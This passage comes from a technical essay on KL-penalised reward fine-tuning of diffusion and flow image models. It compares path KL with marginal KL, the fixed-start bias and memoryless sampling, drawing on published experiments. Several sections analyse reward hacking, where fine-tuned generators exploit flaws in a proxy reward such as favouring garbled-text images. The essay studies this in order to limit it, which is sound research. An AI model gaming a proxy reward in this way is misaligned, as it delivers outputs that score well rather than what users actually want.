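The integrand measures the difference between the two models' drifts when their processes are run in reverse, from image to noise. A process with drift b and noise σ_t has reverse drift −b + σ_t²∇log p_t, so the two reverse drifts differ by σ_t² g_t − Δb. Dividing this difference by σ_t gives the vector inside the norm. The gap is therefore Girsanov's formula again, applied to the two noising processes started from the same image. This agrees with the chain rule, in which the gap compares histories given x_0.

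### When the gap is zero

A norm is zero only when the vector is, so the gap vanishes exactly when

Δb(x_t, t) = σ_t² ∇log( p_t(x_t) / q_t(x_t) )

at every t and at every x_t that the fine-tuned model can reach. In discrete time, the condition is p_θ(x_t | x_{t−1}) = p_pre(x_t | x_{t−1}) at every step. Both say that the two models have the same noising process. Fine-tuning may then change how often each image appears, but not the distribution of noisy images that lead to it.

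An ideal path penalty produces this kind of change when training is free to choose everything else. Passaro and colleagues argue that because the reward depends only on x_0, training can set the conditional term to zero for any distribution of images, which reduces the penalty without losing any reward. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) proves that its optimal process has the same property. The distribution of the whole path given the final sample, called a bridge, is identical to the pretrained one. The paper argues that preserving bridges helps to stop samples from leaving the support of the pretrained distribution. A finite marginal KL already rules that out, so the more specific benefit is that none of the penalty comes from changes that don't affect the images. Passaro and colleagues' argument assumes that training can choose the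 joint distribution of images and starting noise, but a real sampler always starts from the same Gaussian.

A real network may be far from this optimum even when it models its images well. Suppose both models predict exactly the right velocity for their own images, in the sense that each velocity is what perfect flow-matching training on those images would give. The distributions p_t and q_t are then the same for every η, and so is the marginal KL. Path KL is not. Under the mixture x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, the scores differ by (1 − t)/t times Δv in size. Substituting this into the gap formula gives (our own derivation, for constant η)

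- marginal KL = ∫_0^1 [(1 − t)/t] E‖Δv‖² dt
- gap = (1 − η)²/(4η) × marginal KL
- path KL = (1 + η)²/(4η) × marginal KL

| Noise level η | Path KL ÷ marginal KL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 3.03 |
| 0.01 | 25.5 |
| 0 (deterministic) | infinite |

All of these rows involve the same networks and the same images. At η = 1 the gap is zero because the sampler reverses the same standard noising process for both models. With less noise, each step is more predictable, so an observer of the run can tell the two models apart more easily. Raising the noise above η = 1 also loosens the bound. At η = 2 the ratio is again 1.13, because the drift has to change more to compensate for the added noise.

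The assumption of exact velocities suits some training methods better than others. DiffusionNFT mixes fresh noise into finished images in the standard way and trains the velocity on the result, which pulls the network towards the correct velocity for its own images. Passaro and colleagues note that such methods rely on the noising process being preserved. Methods like DPOK adjust the denoising steps along sampled trajectories, and their reward gradient does not push the model to keep the noising process fixed.

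### A two-variable example

One denoising step and one-number images are enough to see how large the gap can become (our own construction). Let the starting noise x_T be standard normal, and let the pretrained model produce

x_0 = ρ x_T + √(1 − ρ²) ε

with ε another standard normal and ρ between 0 and 1. The image x_0 is then standard normal for every ρ. What changes is how much of the image the starting noise decides. At ρ = 0 it decides nothing, so the sampler is memoryless, and as ρ approaches 1 it decides almost everything.

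If fine-tuning adds a constant m to every image, the image distribution changes from N(0, 1) to N(m, 1), so the marginal KL is m²/2. Given x_T, the original and fine-tuned distributions are Gaussians whose means are still m apart but whose variance is only 1 − ρ², so the path KL is m²/(2(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.9 and m = 1, the shift is one standard deviation of the images, but 2.3 standard deviations of the noise that is left once x_T is known.

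By the chain rule, the path KL exceeds the marginal KL by the KL between the two models' distributions of x_T given x_0. The pretrained model's distribution has mean ρx_0 and the fine-tuned model's has mean ρ(x_0 − m), both with variance 1 − ρ². The KL between them is ρ²m²/(2(1 − ρ²)), and adding the marginal KL, m²/2, gives the path KL.

Suppose fine-tuning instead replaces ρ with −ρ, so that x_0 = −ρx_T + √(1 − ρ²) ε. The images are still standard normal, so the marginal KL is zero. For a given x_T, the two models' means differ by 2ρx_T. The square of this difference averages 4ρ² over x_T, so the path KL is 4ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²)) = 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

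| ρ | Shift by 1: marginal KL | Shift by 1: path KL | Ratio | Sign flip: marginal KL | Sign flip: path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 25.1 | 50 | 0 | 98.5 |

The sign flip shows that no constant C can guarantee that path KL is at most C times marginal KL, because at ρ = 0.9 this would require 8.5 ≤ C × 0. Path KL therefore gives a trainer an upper limit on the images' drift, but no lower limit.

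The flip is wasteful, since the pretrained model makes the same images for free. It would be natural to suppose that the large ratio for the shift comes from similar waste. It does not. The log-ratio between the shifted model and the pretrained one is

[ m(x_0 − ρx_T) − m²/2 ] / (1 − ρ²)

which is linear in x_0 and x_T. Its average therefore depends only on their means, and it equals m²/(2(1 − ρ²)) for every model that draws x_T from N(0, 1) and produces images distributed as N(m, 1). For any such model, path KL is this number plus the KL of that model from the shifted one, which cannot be negative. So 2.6 nats is the lowest possible price for moving the images by 0.5 nats when ρ = 0.9 and the starting noise stays as it was.

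The same thing can happen gradually with two coordinates, which matters because a sign flip may look too drastic for gradient descent to reach. Let x_T be a pair of independent standard normals, and let fine-tuning rotate it by an angle φ before the step. Rotation leaves a round Gaussian unchanged, so the distribution of images is the same for every φ. The path KL is 2ρ²(1 − cos φ)/(1 − ρ²), which at ρ = 0.9 is 0.13 nats for 10 degrees, 8.5 for 90 degrees and 17.1 for 180 degrees. The constant is therefore missing for small changes as well as large ones. In a model of realistic size, small rotations can also add up. If all 8,192 pairs of numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent behaved like this and fine-tuning rotated each by one degree, path KL would be about 10.6 nats and marginal KL would still be zero. A user who kept the same random seed would get a slightly different picture, but the distribution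 of pictures over all seeds would not change.

Rotations have a counterpart in continuous time. Split the change in drift into two parts, Δb = ∇φ_t + w_t, where φ_t is now a function of x_t and w_t satisfies ∇·(p_t w_t) = 0. The condition on w_t means that it circulates probability without piling it up anywhere, so it drops out of the Fokker–Planck equation and has no effect on p_t at any time. The two parts are also orthogonal on average, and g_t is itself a gradient, so the gap separates (our own derivation):

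gap = ½ ∫ E‖σ_t g_t − ∇φ_t/σ_t‖² dt + ½ ∫ E‖w_t‖²/σ_t² dt

The circulating part, w_t, increases the gap between path KL and marginal KL by exactly as much as it increases path KL. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) applies this kind of split, a Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, to the errors of a learned score. It proves an upper bound on marginal KL and shows that the bound also follows from Girsanov's theorem with one more assumption. Removing w_t from the fine-tuned drift would lower path KL without changing the output distribution, but finding w_t requires the density p_t, or at least its score.

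For the same reason, path KL can fall while marginal KL rises. With ρ = 0.9, if training moves from the sign-flipped model to one with the original sign and a shift of 1, path KL drops from 8.5 to 2.6 nats while marginal KL rises from 0 to 0.5 nats. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2025) points out that an update that lowers its training objective, which is also a path KL and an upper bound on the marginal divergence, need not lower the marginal divergence.

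A summary of the theory in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* states that a stronger penalty lowers path KL, and cites the data-processing bound to conclude that marginal KL falls too. The bound shows only that the upper limit on marginal KL falls. Marginal KL does fall with path KL at the exact optimum for the memoryless sampler that the paper uses, because the two are equal there. Partway through training, the network may not satisfy the condition for equality, so the two can move in opposite directions.

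## What a path penalty converges to when the starting noise is fixed

DPOK's bound requires the fine-tuned sampler to draw its starting noise x_T from the same standard Gaussian as the pretrained one. Because of this fixed start, maximising reward minus β times path KL may not produce the exponential tilt, even with a perfect network and unlimited training.

### The optimum with a free start and with a fixed one

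Extend the tilt from images to whole trajectories:

p_tilt(x_0, ..., x_T) = p_pre(x_0, ..., x_T) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z

with the same Z as before. The substitution that solved the image-level problem works again. For any distribution p over trajectories,

E_p[r(x_0)] − β KL(p ‖ p_pre) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

where both KLs are over trajectories. If training can choose everything, including the distribution of x_T, the optimum is p_tilt. Adding up all the trajectories that end at x_0 shows that its images follow the exponential tilt. The gap is zero, because the extra factor depends only on x_0 and cancels once x_0 is given. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, proves this result in continuous time, under conditions on the smoothness and growth of the solution.

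The starting noise at this optimum is no longer standard normal. Its density is

p_tilt(x_T) = p(x_T) Z(x_T) / Z,  with Z(x_T) = E_pre[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_T]

where p(x_T) is the standard Gaussian. Z(x_T) measures how promising a starting noise is. It averages the exponentiated reward over the images that the pretrained model makes from x_T, and the optimum draws promising noises more often.

Now suppose that x_T has to stay standard normal, as in DPOK. The chain rule splits the KL that training is trying to reduce:

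KL(p ‖ p_tilt) = KL(p(x_T) ‖ p_tilt(x_T)) + E_{x_T} [ KL( p(x_0, ..., x_{T−1} | x_T) ‖ p_tilt(x_0, ..., x_{T−1} | x_T) ) ]

Training cannot change the first term. It can bring the second to zero by matching p_tilt separately for each starting noise, which gives

p_fix(x_0, ..., x_{T−1} | x_T) = p_pre(x_0, ..., x_{T−1} | x_T) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T)

Each noise now has its own normaliser. Averaging over x_T and applying Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images:

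p_fix(x_0) = p_pre(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) E_pre[ 1/Z(x_T) | x_0 ]

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this departure from the tilt the "initial value function bias". It points out that language models don't have this bias because text generation has no starting noise for the response to depend on.

The last factor in p_fix(x_0) lowers the probability of an image if the noises that lead to it tend to produce high-reward images. With the starting noise fixed, fine-tuning can only move probability between images that the same noise can produce. Suppose that noise A leads to image 1 or 2 and noise B leads to image 3 or 4, all equally often, and that images 1, 2 and 3 have reward 2 while image 4 has reward 0 (own construction). At β = 1, the tilt gives images 1, 2 and 3 a share of 32% each. With a fixed start, images 1 and 2 stay at 25% each because they have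 the same reward and share noise A, while image 3 rises to 44%. Lowering β widens this gap, as image 3 approaches 50% and images 1 and 2 stay at 25%.

The gap at this optimum has a simple form. Once both x_0 and x_T are given, the factors exp(r(x_0)/β) and 1/Z(x_T) are constants, so the two models agree on everything in between. They can differ only in which starting noise they infer from an image:

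gap = E_{x_0 ∼ p_fix} [ KL( p_fix(x_T | x_0) ‖ p_pre(x_T | x_0) ) ]

By the formula above, p_fix(x_T | x_0) is proportional to p_pre(x_T | x_0) / Z(x_T). After fine-tuning, a given image is therefore more likely than before to have come from an unpromising noise, one with a low Z(x_T).

The denoising steps themselves are the same with a free start as with a fixed one. In continuous time, both optima add σ_t² ∇log E_pre[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t] to the drift, which pushes x_t towards noisy images from which the pretrained model would do well. A perfectly trained sampler with a fixed start has therefore learned the right steps and applies them to the wrong mixture of noises. (With a finite number of steps, the optimal step is not exactly Gaussian in general, so a sampler like DPOK's can only approximate it.)

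### How much of the reward signal is lost

We now add a linear reward r(x_0) = a x_0 to the two-variable Gaussian model from the discussion of the gap, in which the images are x_0 = ρx_T + √(1 − ρ²) ε. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(a x_0/β) moves its mean by a/β times its variance. The images have variance 1 overall, so tilting their distribution shifts their mean by a/β. Given x_T, their variance is only 1 − ρ², so the fixed-start optimum shifts their mean by a(1 − ρ²)/β (own derivation).

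With a free start, the distribution of x_T shifts by ρa/β, which shifts the images by ρ²a/β. Fixing the start removes this part of the image shift, which is 81% of the total at ρ = 0.9. With a = β = 1, the images then shift by 0.19 instead of 1, the path KL is 0.095 nats, and the marginal KL is 0.018 nats.

In this example, the bias has the same effect as a larger penalty weight. Replacing β with β(1 − ρ²) would give the right distribution of images, and a trainer who tuned β by looking at samples would never notice a problem. But no single β can correct the bias when an image has several attributes that depend on the starting noise to different degrees. If the reward rises equally with two independent attributes, one with ρ = 0.9 and the other with ρ = 0.1, they shift by 0.19 and 0.99 at a = β = 1, whereas the tilt would shift both by 1. Fixing the starting noise favours attributes that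 the later sampler noise can still change, whether or not they raise the reward most.

The bias is largest when the starting noise fully determines the outcome. Suppose that the pretrained model makes two types of image equally often, that x_T alone determines the type, and that the rewards are 0 and 2. At β = 1, the tilt gives the better type e²/(1 + e²), or 88% of samples. If the distribution of x_T is fixed, that share stays at 50%, because each x_T can produce only one type. In the formula, the normaliser's factor 1/Z(x_T) = e⁻² cancels the reward's factor e² for the better type. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues likewise observe that this kind of fine-tuning has no effect on samplers that add no noise after x_T.

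Path KL and marginal KL are both zero here, so the gap between them is too. A small gap is therefore not evidence that training has reached the reward-tilted distribution.

Most samplers lie somewhere in between. Let the starting noise predict the type correctly with probability c, so that c = 0.5 means it has no influence and c = 1 means it decides (own arithmetic, with rewards 0 and 2 and β = 1):

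| Probability c that the noise predicts the type | Better type under the tilt | Better type with a fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 53% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |

At c = 0.9, lowering β to about 0.59 would restore the 88%. At c = 1, no value of β would.

### Learning the starting distribution

One remedy is to let the sampler start from p_tilt(x_T) after all. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* does this with a method called ELEGANT, which has three stages:

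1. Run the pretrained model from many starting noises, and train a network to predict β log Z(x_T) from x_T.
2. Train a second diffusion process that turns a fixed point into a sample from the re-weighted noise distribution. A Gaussian with a learned mean would be simpler, but the distribution may have several separate peaks.
3. Fine-tune the main model with its starting noise drawn from this second process.

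To make an image, the sampler runs the two processes one after the other.

Estimating Z(x_T) directly in the first stage means predicting exp(r(x_0)/β), which is numerically unstable when β is small. The paper recommends predicting the reward itself instead, which is accurate up to a constant if the reward varies around its prediction in the same way for every starting noise. Otherwise, the weights can be wrong. For example, a noise that always gives reward 1 has the same average reward as one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, but at β = 1 the second should get 1.54 times the weight of the first (own arithmetic).

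Tang's analysis separates the problem in a similar way. For each starting noise, it finds the best drift and the value v(x_T) that this drift achieves, and then it chooses the distribution of starting noises. In the notation here, the objective is

E[r(x_0)] − β × { ½ ∫ E[‖Δb‖²/σ_t²] dt + KL(p_θ(x_T) ‖ p(x_T)) }

The second choice is an ordinary tilting problem with v in place of the reward, so the best start is proportional to p(x_T) exp(v(x_T)/β). The proof then shows that exp(v(x_T)/β) = Z(x_T), which recovers p_tilt. (The objective printed in the ELEGANT paper gives the KL of the starting noise only half this weight. That looks like a slip, since the optimal start stated in the same paper requires the full weight.)

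Tang also shows that if the steps are optimal and only the start is wrong, the total variation between the distribution of the resulting images and the tilt is at most √(K/2), where K is the KL of the actual start from the ideal one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. For a standard normal start, K is the term that training could not change, and βK is how far the best achievable objective falls short. In the two-type example, K is 0.43 nats, so the bound is 0.47, and the actual total variation is 0.38 (own arithmetic).

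In experiments, ELEGANT did well against a KL-penalised reinforcement learning baseline, described in the paper as an improved version of DPOK and DDPO. One test used DNA sequences of eight letters, for which the true binding activity is known. Both methods trained against a learned proxy with the same penalty weight:

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 |
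| Reinforcement learning with KL | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The run without a penalty has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward, which is a clear case of reward hacking. The difference between the other two runs is harder to interpret because ELEGANT also differentiates through the reward model and the baseline does not, so ELEGANT's advantage may not come from the learned start at all. Running ELEGANT with and without the second stage, and changing nothing else, would settle this, but the main experiments do not include that comparison.

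Wang and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs*, extend the framework of ELEGANT and Tang to other costs on the path, but they drop the free start and optimise only the drift. With a KL cost, their problem therefore has the fixed-start optimum.

### Making the sampler forget its starting noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the starting distribution fixed and change the sampler noise during fine-tuning. If x_T and x_0 are independent under the pretrained model, Z(x_T) equals the same constant Z for every starting noise. The correction factor is then constant, so the fixed-start optimum is the exponential tilt, and there is no need to train a second model.

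For flow models, the memoryless schedule is the noise level η = 1 in the family of samplers described earlier, so σ_t² = 2t/(1 − t). The noise is infinite at t = 1, where x_t is pure noise anyway, and falls to zero as t approaches 0 and the image forms. For diffusion models, the memoryless schedule gives the sampler of DDPM, the 2020 method that most later diffusion models build on. *DPOK* uses a denoising chain of the DDPM form, so its bias may be small with the usual variances. The bias matters more for flow models and for diffusion models that use DDIM, a later sampler that people usually run without noise.

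In continuous time, any constant η above zero, not just η = 1, makes the image independent of the starting noise, because the total noise near t = 1 is still infinite (own calculation). A real sampler has to avoid this infinity, so some correlation remains, and its size depends strongly on η. If the images are standard normal and the sampler starts at t = 1 − 1/40, the correlation is about (1/40)^η, which is 0.03 at η = 1, 0.16 at η = 0.5 and 0.69 at η = 0.1. With a linear reward, fixing the starting noise then removes less than 0.1%, about 3% and about 48% of the intended shift, respectively.

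Another reason to choose η = 1 is that users normally want to fine-tune with noise and then generate images without it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this gives the tilt only if fine-tuning used the memoryless schedule. The condition for a zero gap shows why (own derivation). At the optimum, the drift has to change by σ_t² ∇log(p_t/q_t), where p_t and q_t are the fine-tuned and pretrained distributions of x_t. For constant η, the velocity therefore changes, up to sign, by 2η/(1 + η) × t/(1 − t) × ∇log(p_t/q_t). A network that is valid for every sampler needs the same change without the factor 2η/(1 + η), which equals 1 only at η = 1. At η = 0.5 the factor is two thirds, so the network would be correct for the sampler it trained with but wrong for the deterministic one.

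### The Adjoint Matching experiments

Adjoint Matching is also the name of a training algorithm. It runs the sampler with memoryless noise and takes the gradient of the reward at the finished image. It then carries this gradient back along the trajectory, through the dynamics of the pretrained model, to find how a small change at each step would affect the reward. It trains the network by least squares to change its velocity in that direction. The algorithm omits the exact gradient's terms from the fine-tuned part of the drift, which average to zero at the optimum. Unlike DPOK, it needs a differentiable reward model.

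The main test fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward, with 40,000 training prompts per run, three runs per method and 1,000 test prompts. The figures below are for images generated without sampler noise. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, HPSv2 is a preference score not used in training, and diversity is the average distance between images made for the same prompt. The DRaFT-1 baseline has no KL penalty and follows the reward gradient through only the last denoising step.

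| Method | β | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.001 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.0004 | 31.64 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.00008 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At the weakest penalty, Adjoint Matching scores the same as DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 to within the error bars and keeps considerably more diversity. Raising β lowers the preference score somewhat and increases diversity, as expected. The values of β are very small, as they were in DPOK.

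The comparison is good evidence for the algorithm but not for the memoryless schedule, because every method in it, including the baselines, fine-tuned on that schedule. The paper tests the schedule on a one-dimensional toy model, where constant sampler noise led to the wrong distribution and memoryless noise led to the tilted one. For real images, nobody can compute the tilted distribution to check the result, and a somewhat different distribution would get much the same scores in the table.

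### What memoryless noise costs

In the Adjoint Matching experiments, the pretrained model made worse images with memoryless noise than with no noise, although in theory the quality should match. Without noise, ClipScore was 28.32 and HPSv2 was 17.89. With memoryless noise, they fell to 24.15 and 16.19. A sampler with a limited number of steps handles very large noise badly, and fine-tuning then trains on these poorer samples.

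Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues at Meta ran into the same difficulty in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026). When they used Adjoint Matching on four image generators, they had to develop a new numerical method for the memoryless process, and they found this method "essential for stable training".

Their experiment also offers an unusual check on the theory, because the target tilt is a known distribution. The reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Ideally, this reward equals the log of the density ratio of real to generated images, so the tilt at β = 1 is the distribution of real images. Training at β = 1 did bring the generated images closer to real ones in 15 of 16 comparisons (four generators, each measured in four feature spaces). If training had reached the ideal optimum, β = 1 should have been best, but the distance was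 smallest at a β of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 and grew again below that.

The sampler is only one possible reason. The simple classifier used only certain features of each image, so its reward may have been too weak, and 3,000 training steps may not have been enough. The runs with smaller β used an additional penalty to smooth the reward. Still, a theorem about the optimum is a poor guide to choosing β for a real training run.

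Guo, Sheng and colleagues, including Tang, go further in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (2026) and remove the noise from fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their deterministic method does not produce the exact tilt, but argue that it avoids "extremely large noise" at the start of sampling and converges much faster. Since path KL is infinite for any change to a deterministic sampler, they penalise the size of the change in velocity instead. In its basic form, this penalty is a velocity anchor. It stays finite, so the method can change an image even though the starting noise determines it completely.

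The optimum can be derived when images are standard normal under the pretrained model and the reward is a x_0. If the penalty is β times half the integrated squared change in velocity, every image moves by (π/2) a/β, about 1.57 times as far as under the tilt (own derivation). Adjusting β would correct this, as in the earlier Gaussian example, but it would not do so for rewards and images in general.

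Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on SiT-XL/2, a generator with 675 million parameters, using HPSv2 as the training reward. They also tried a shortcut that carries the reward gradient back through only the last few steps. The rows below all use the basic squared penalty:

| Steps the gradient passes through | Sampler noise in training | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.183 | −0.658 |
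| All 50 | yes | 0.279 | −0.084 |
| All 50 | no | 0.290 | 0.185 |
| Last 10 | yes | 0.319 | 0.491 |
| Last 10 | no | 0.316 | 0.450 |
| Last 12 | yes | 0.318 | 0.522 |
| Last 12 | no | 0.321 | 0.477 |

Removing the noise helped over the full trajectory, which supports the objection. With the shortcut, removing the noise made little difference to HPSv2, and the noisy version had the higher ImageReward. The shortcut helped far more than removing the noise did, and it also saved the most time. On the larger generator FLUX.2-Klein, an update of the deterministic method took 345 seconds over the full trajectory and 32 seconds when the gradient passed through only the last step.

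These scores measure how much reward each method gains, not how close it comes to the tilt. A method that overshoots the tilt could score higher on all of them, including the training reward. On FLUX.2-Klein, Guo and colleagues also found that most versions of their method kept far more of the pretrained model's diversity than DRaFT-1 did. They did not run the memoryless version there, so it remains open whether giving up the exact tilt reduces diversity in a large model.

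## What a KL limit allows a reward-hacking model to do

Path KL is never smaller than marginal KL, so a cap on path KL also limits how far the images drift, however loose the bound is. A loose bound reduces the reward the model can reach, because changes to the trajectories that do not show in the images also count toward the cap.

### Lost reward and the temptation to lower β

He and colleagues measured how much reward a penalty can cost. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to draw the requested number of objects. The training prompts asked for one to nine objects, and the test prompts asked for ten or eleven. All fine-tuned models had 2,000 training steps:

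| Penalty weight β | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects | Accuracy, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Users do want the right number of objects, so the stronger penalty blocked a real improvement. A penalty on marginal KL would also lower the reward somewhat, so the table does not show how much of the reduction comes from path KL being a loose bound on marginal KL. Someone training a model who sees results like these will usually lower β.

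Lowering β corrects for a loose bound if the bound is equally loose for every change, meaning that path KL is c times marginal KL for every model that training can reach. A penalty of β times path KL is then a penalty of βc times marginal KL, so dividing β by c gives the intended exponential tilt. For example, with exactly correct velocities and a sampler noise level of η = 0.1, c is 3.03, so a path penalty with β = 0.033 gives the same images as a marginal penalty with β = 0.1.

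Problems arise when some changes require more path KL than others, as in the earlier Gaussian example, where the starting noise largely determined one attribute (ρ = 0.9) and barely affected the other (ρ = 0.1). Suppose the first attribute is better layout, a real improvement, and the second is a gaudy texture, an exploit (own construction).

With a path penalty at β = 1, the layout improves by only 0.19 standard deviations. The trainer lowers β to 0.19, which moves the layout by the intended 1 standard deviation but also moves the texture by 5.2 standard deviations. The marginal KL is 0.5 nats for the layout and 13.6 nats for the texture. A marginal penalty with β = 1 would have moved both by 1 standard deviation, with a marginal KL of 0.5 nats each.

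The total path KL in this example is 16.3 nats and the total marginal KL is 14.1, a ratio of 1.16. A researcher who measured both totals would conclude that the bound was nearly tight, although the penalty had favoured the exploit by a factor of five. To find out whether a path penalty distorts the result, one has to compare how heavily it penalises different changes.

Real samplers may have a similar imbalance. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues found that early denoising steps determine the broad kind of image, while later steps add fine detail (*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). Unless the sampler is memoryless, the starting noise therefore probably influences layout more than texture.

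### The price of an exploit

Let A be some type of image that the reward model overrates, such as pictures filled with garbled text. The pretrained model makes images of this type with probability q, and the fine-tuned model makes them with probability p. Replacing each image with a yes-or-no answer to "is it in A?" cannot increase the KL, by the data processing inequality, so

marginal KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

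The two sides are equal if fine-tuning changes only how often the type appears, and leaves the mix of images within A and outside A as it was. The right-hand side is therefore the lowest price in nats at which a model can adopt the exploit (own arithmetic):

| Pretrained probability q | In 1% of images | In 10% | In 50% | In all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
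| 1 in 1 million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.15 | 1.75 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

If the pretrained model makes a type of image once in a million attempts, the fine-tuned model can make it half the time with a KL of 6.2 nats and every time with a KL of 13.8 nats. The required KL grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so an exploit a thousand times rarer requires at most 6.9 nats more.

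These are small numbers for a high-dimensional sampler. In the earlier example, moving each number in a Stable Diffusion latent by 1% of the step's standard deviation at each of 50 steps gave a path KL of 41 nats. With a limit of 41 nats, a model could produce only images of a type that has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the pretrained model. Under a memoryless sampler, the ideal path KL equals the marginal KL, so a path KL cap of 13.8 nats also allows the million-to-one exploit.

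DPOK's bound also averages over prompts. If fine-tuning raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to 100% on 1% of the prompts and changes nothing else, it adds only 0.14 nats to the average.

Another way to turn nats into a guarantee is Pinsker's inequality. For any quality score f between 0 and 1,

|E_θ[f] − E_pre[f]| ≤ √(marginal KL / 2)

Average quality can change by at most 0.1 when the marginal KL is 0.02 nats, and by at most 0.5 when it is 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the whole range of the score, so the inequality places no restriction on the change in quality at 2 nats or above.

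The event calculation still gives a useful bound at 2 nats, where the million-to-one exploit can appear in at most about 18% of images. But the trainer needs to know what the exploit is and how often the pretrained model produces it, and a KL penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues give a version of Pinsker's inequality for an imperfectly trained model. In the notation used here, if the training objective is within Δ of its best possible value, the average of any property with values between 0 and 1 is within √(Δ/(2β)) of its average at the optimum. They describe this guarantee as generally loose in practice. At β = 0.001, it restricts the average only if Δ is below 0.002, and the optimum is the one for the proxy reward.

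### What restrained the DPOK runs

The KL penalty in DPOK's runs placed almost no restriction on which images the model could produce. The single-prompt runs used β = 0.001. If training reached the exponential tilt, it would multiply the pretrained model's probability of each image by exp(1000r), up to a constant. A difference of 0.01 in ImageReward would then change the odds between two images by a factor of 22,000. An exploit that made up one in a million of the pretrained model's samples would make up half of the output if it scored just 0.014 higher than everything else. In the multi-prompt runs, the exponent was ten times larger.

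Yet in the rabbit experiment of Fan and colleagues, the model with the penalty made visibly better images than the one without it. One explanation is that fine-tuning a real network adds more path KL than the change in the images requires. On the "Four roses" prompt, the average ImageReward rose by 1.64. At β = 0.001, the penalty would cancel that gain if path KL reached 1,640 nats, which would happen if every latent number moved by 6.3% of its standard deviation at each of 50 steps (own arithmetic). Fine-tuning changes weights that every step and every part of the image share, so small unnecessary shifts are plausible. The penalty may therefore have constrained the trajectories long before it seriously limited which images the model could make. Without a measurement of path KL, this is only a guess.

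Besides the use of LoRA, several settings limited how far the model could move:

- The optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by roughly its learning rate at most in each gradient step. With 10,000 steps and a rate of 0.00001, a weight could travel about 0.1 in total.
- The trainer scaled down any gradient with a norm above 0.1.
- Ratio clipping removed the reward gradient for a denoising step once its probability had changed by more than 0.01% since the model generated the batch.

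Clipping is not a hard limit, although the threshold looks very strict. The first gradient step on a new batch is never clipped, because the model has not changed yet, and it can overshoot the threshold by any amount that the learning rate allows. If each of the 2,000 batches instead moved the centre of a step by only 0.0001 standard deviations, always in the same direction, the total shift would be 0.2 standard deviations, which adds 0.02 nats per step, or 1 nat over 50 steps (own arithmetic).

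LoRA and clipping do not prevent reward hacking by themselves. He and colleagues used both, with the same clipping threshold, and their unpenalised models still hacked the reward. Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety with LoRA when they trained on the gradient of the reward. He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, 30 times DPOK's, so short training with small steps may have done much to limit reward hacking in DPOK. To test this, one could train without the penalty for different lengths of time and compare images at equal reward.

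Interpreting such weights in nats also requires checking how the code averages. DPOK's printed objective sums the KLs of the individual steps. If a program averaged them over 50 steps but left the reward term as a sum, the effective β would be 0.00002 instead of 0.001. Averaging both terms over the steps would preserve their balance. Averaging the KL over the 16,384 latent numbers would reduce the effective β much more, unless the reward term were scaled the same way.

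### Why exact marginal KL would not be enough

Even if a trainer could compute marginal KL exactly and reach the exponential tilt, reward hacking would be possible, because the formula for the tilt does not include true quality.

Under the odds formula in He and colleagues' Proposition 1, if the pretrained model makes two images equally often, the proxy reward alone determines which one the fine-tuned model makes more often. If the proxy gives the worse image a higher reward, the fine-tuned model will make that image more often at every value of β, although a larger β brings the odds closer to even.

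If two images have equal rewards, fine-tuning doesn't change their relative odds. He et al. consider this another failure of the penalty, since an image may be rare under the pretrained model only because that model was bad at generating it.

How far can an error in the reward move the result? Lemma 1 of *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* compares the tilt for the true reward with the tilt for a learned one, assuming that the two rewards never differ by more than ε. In the notation used here, it proves that

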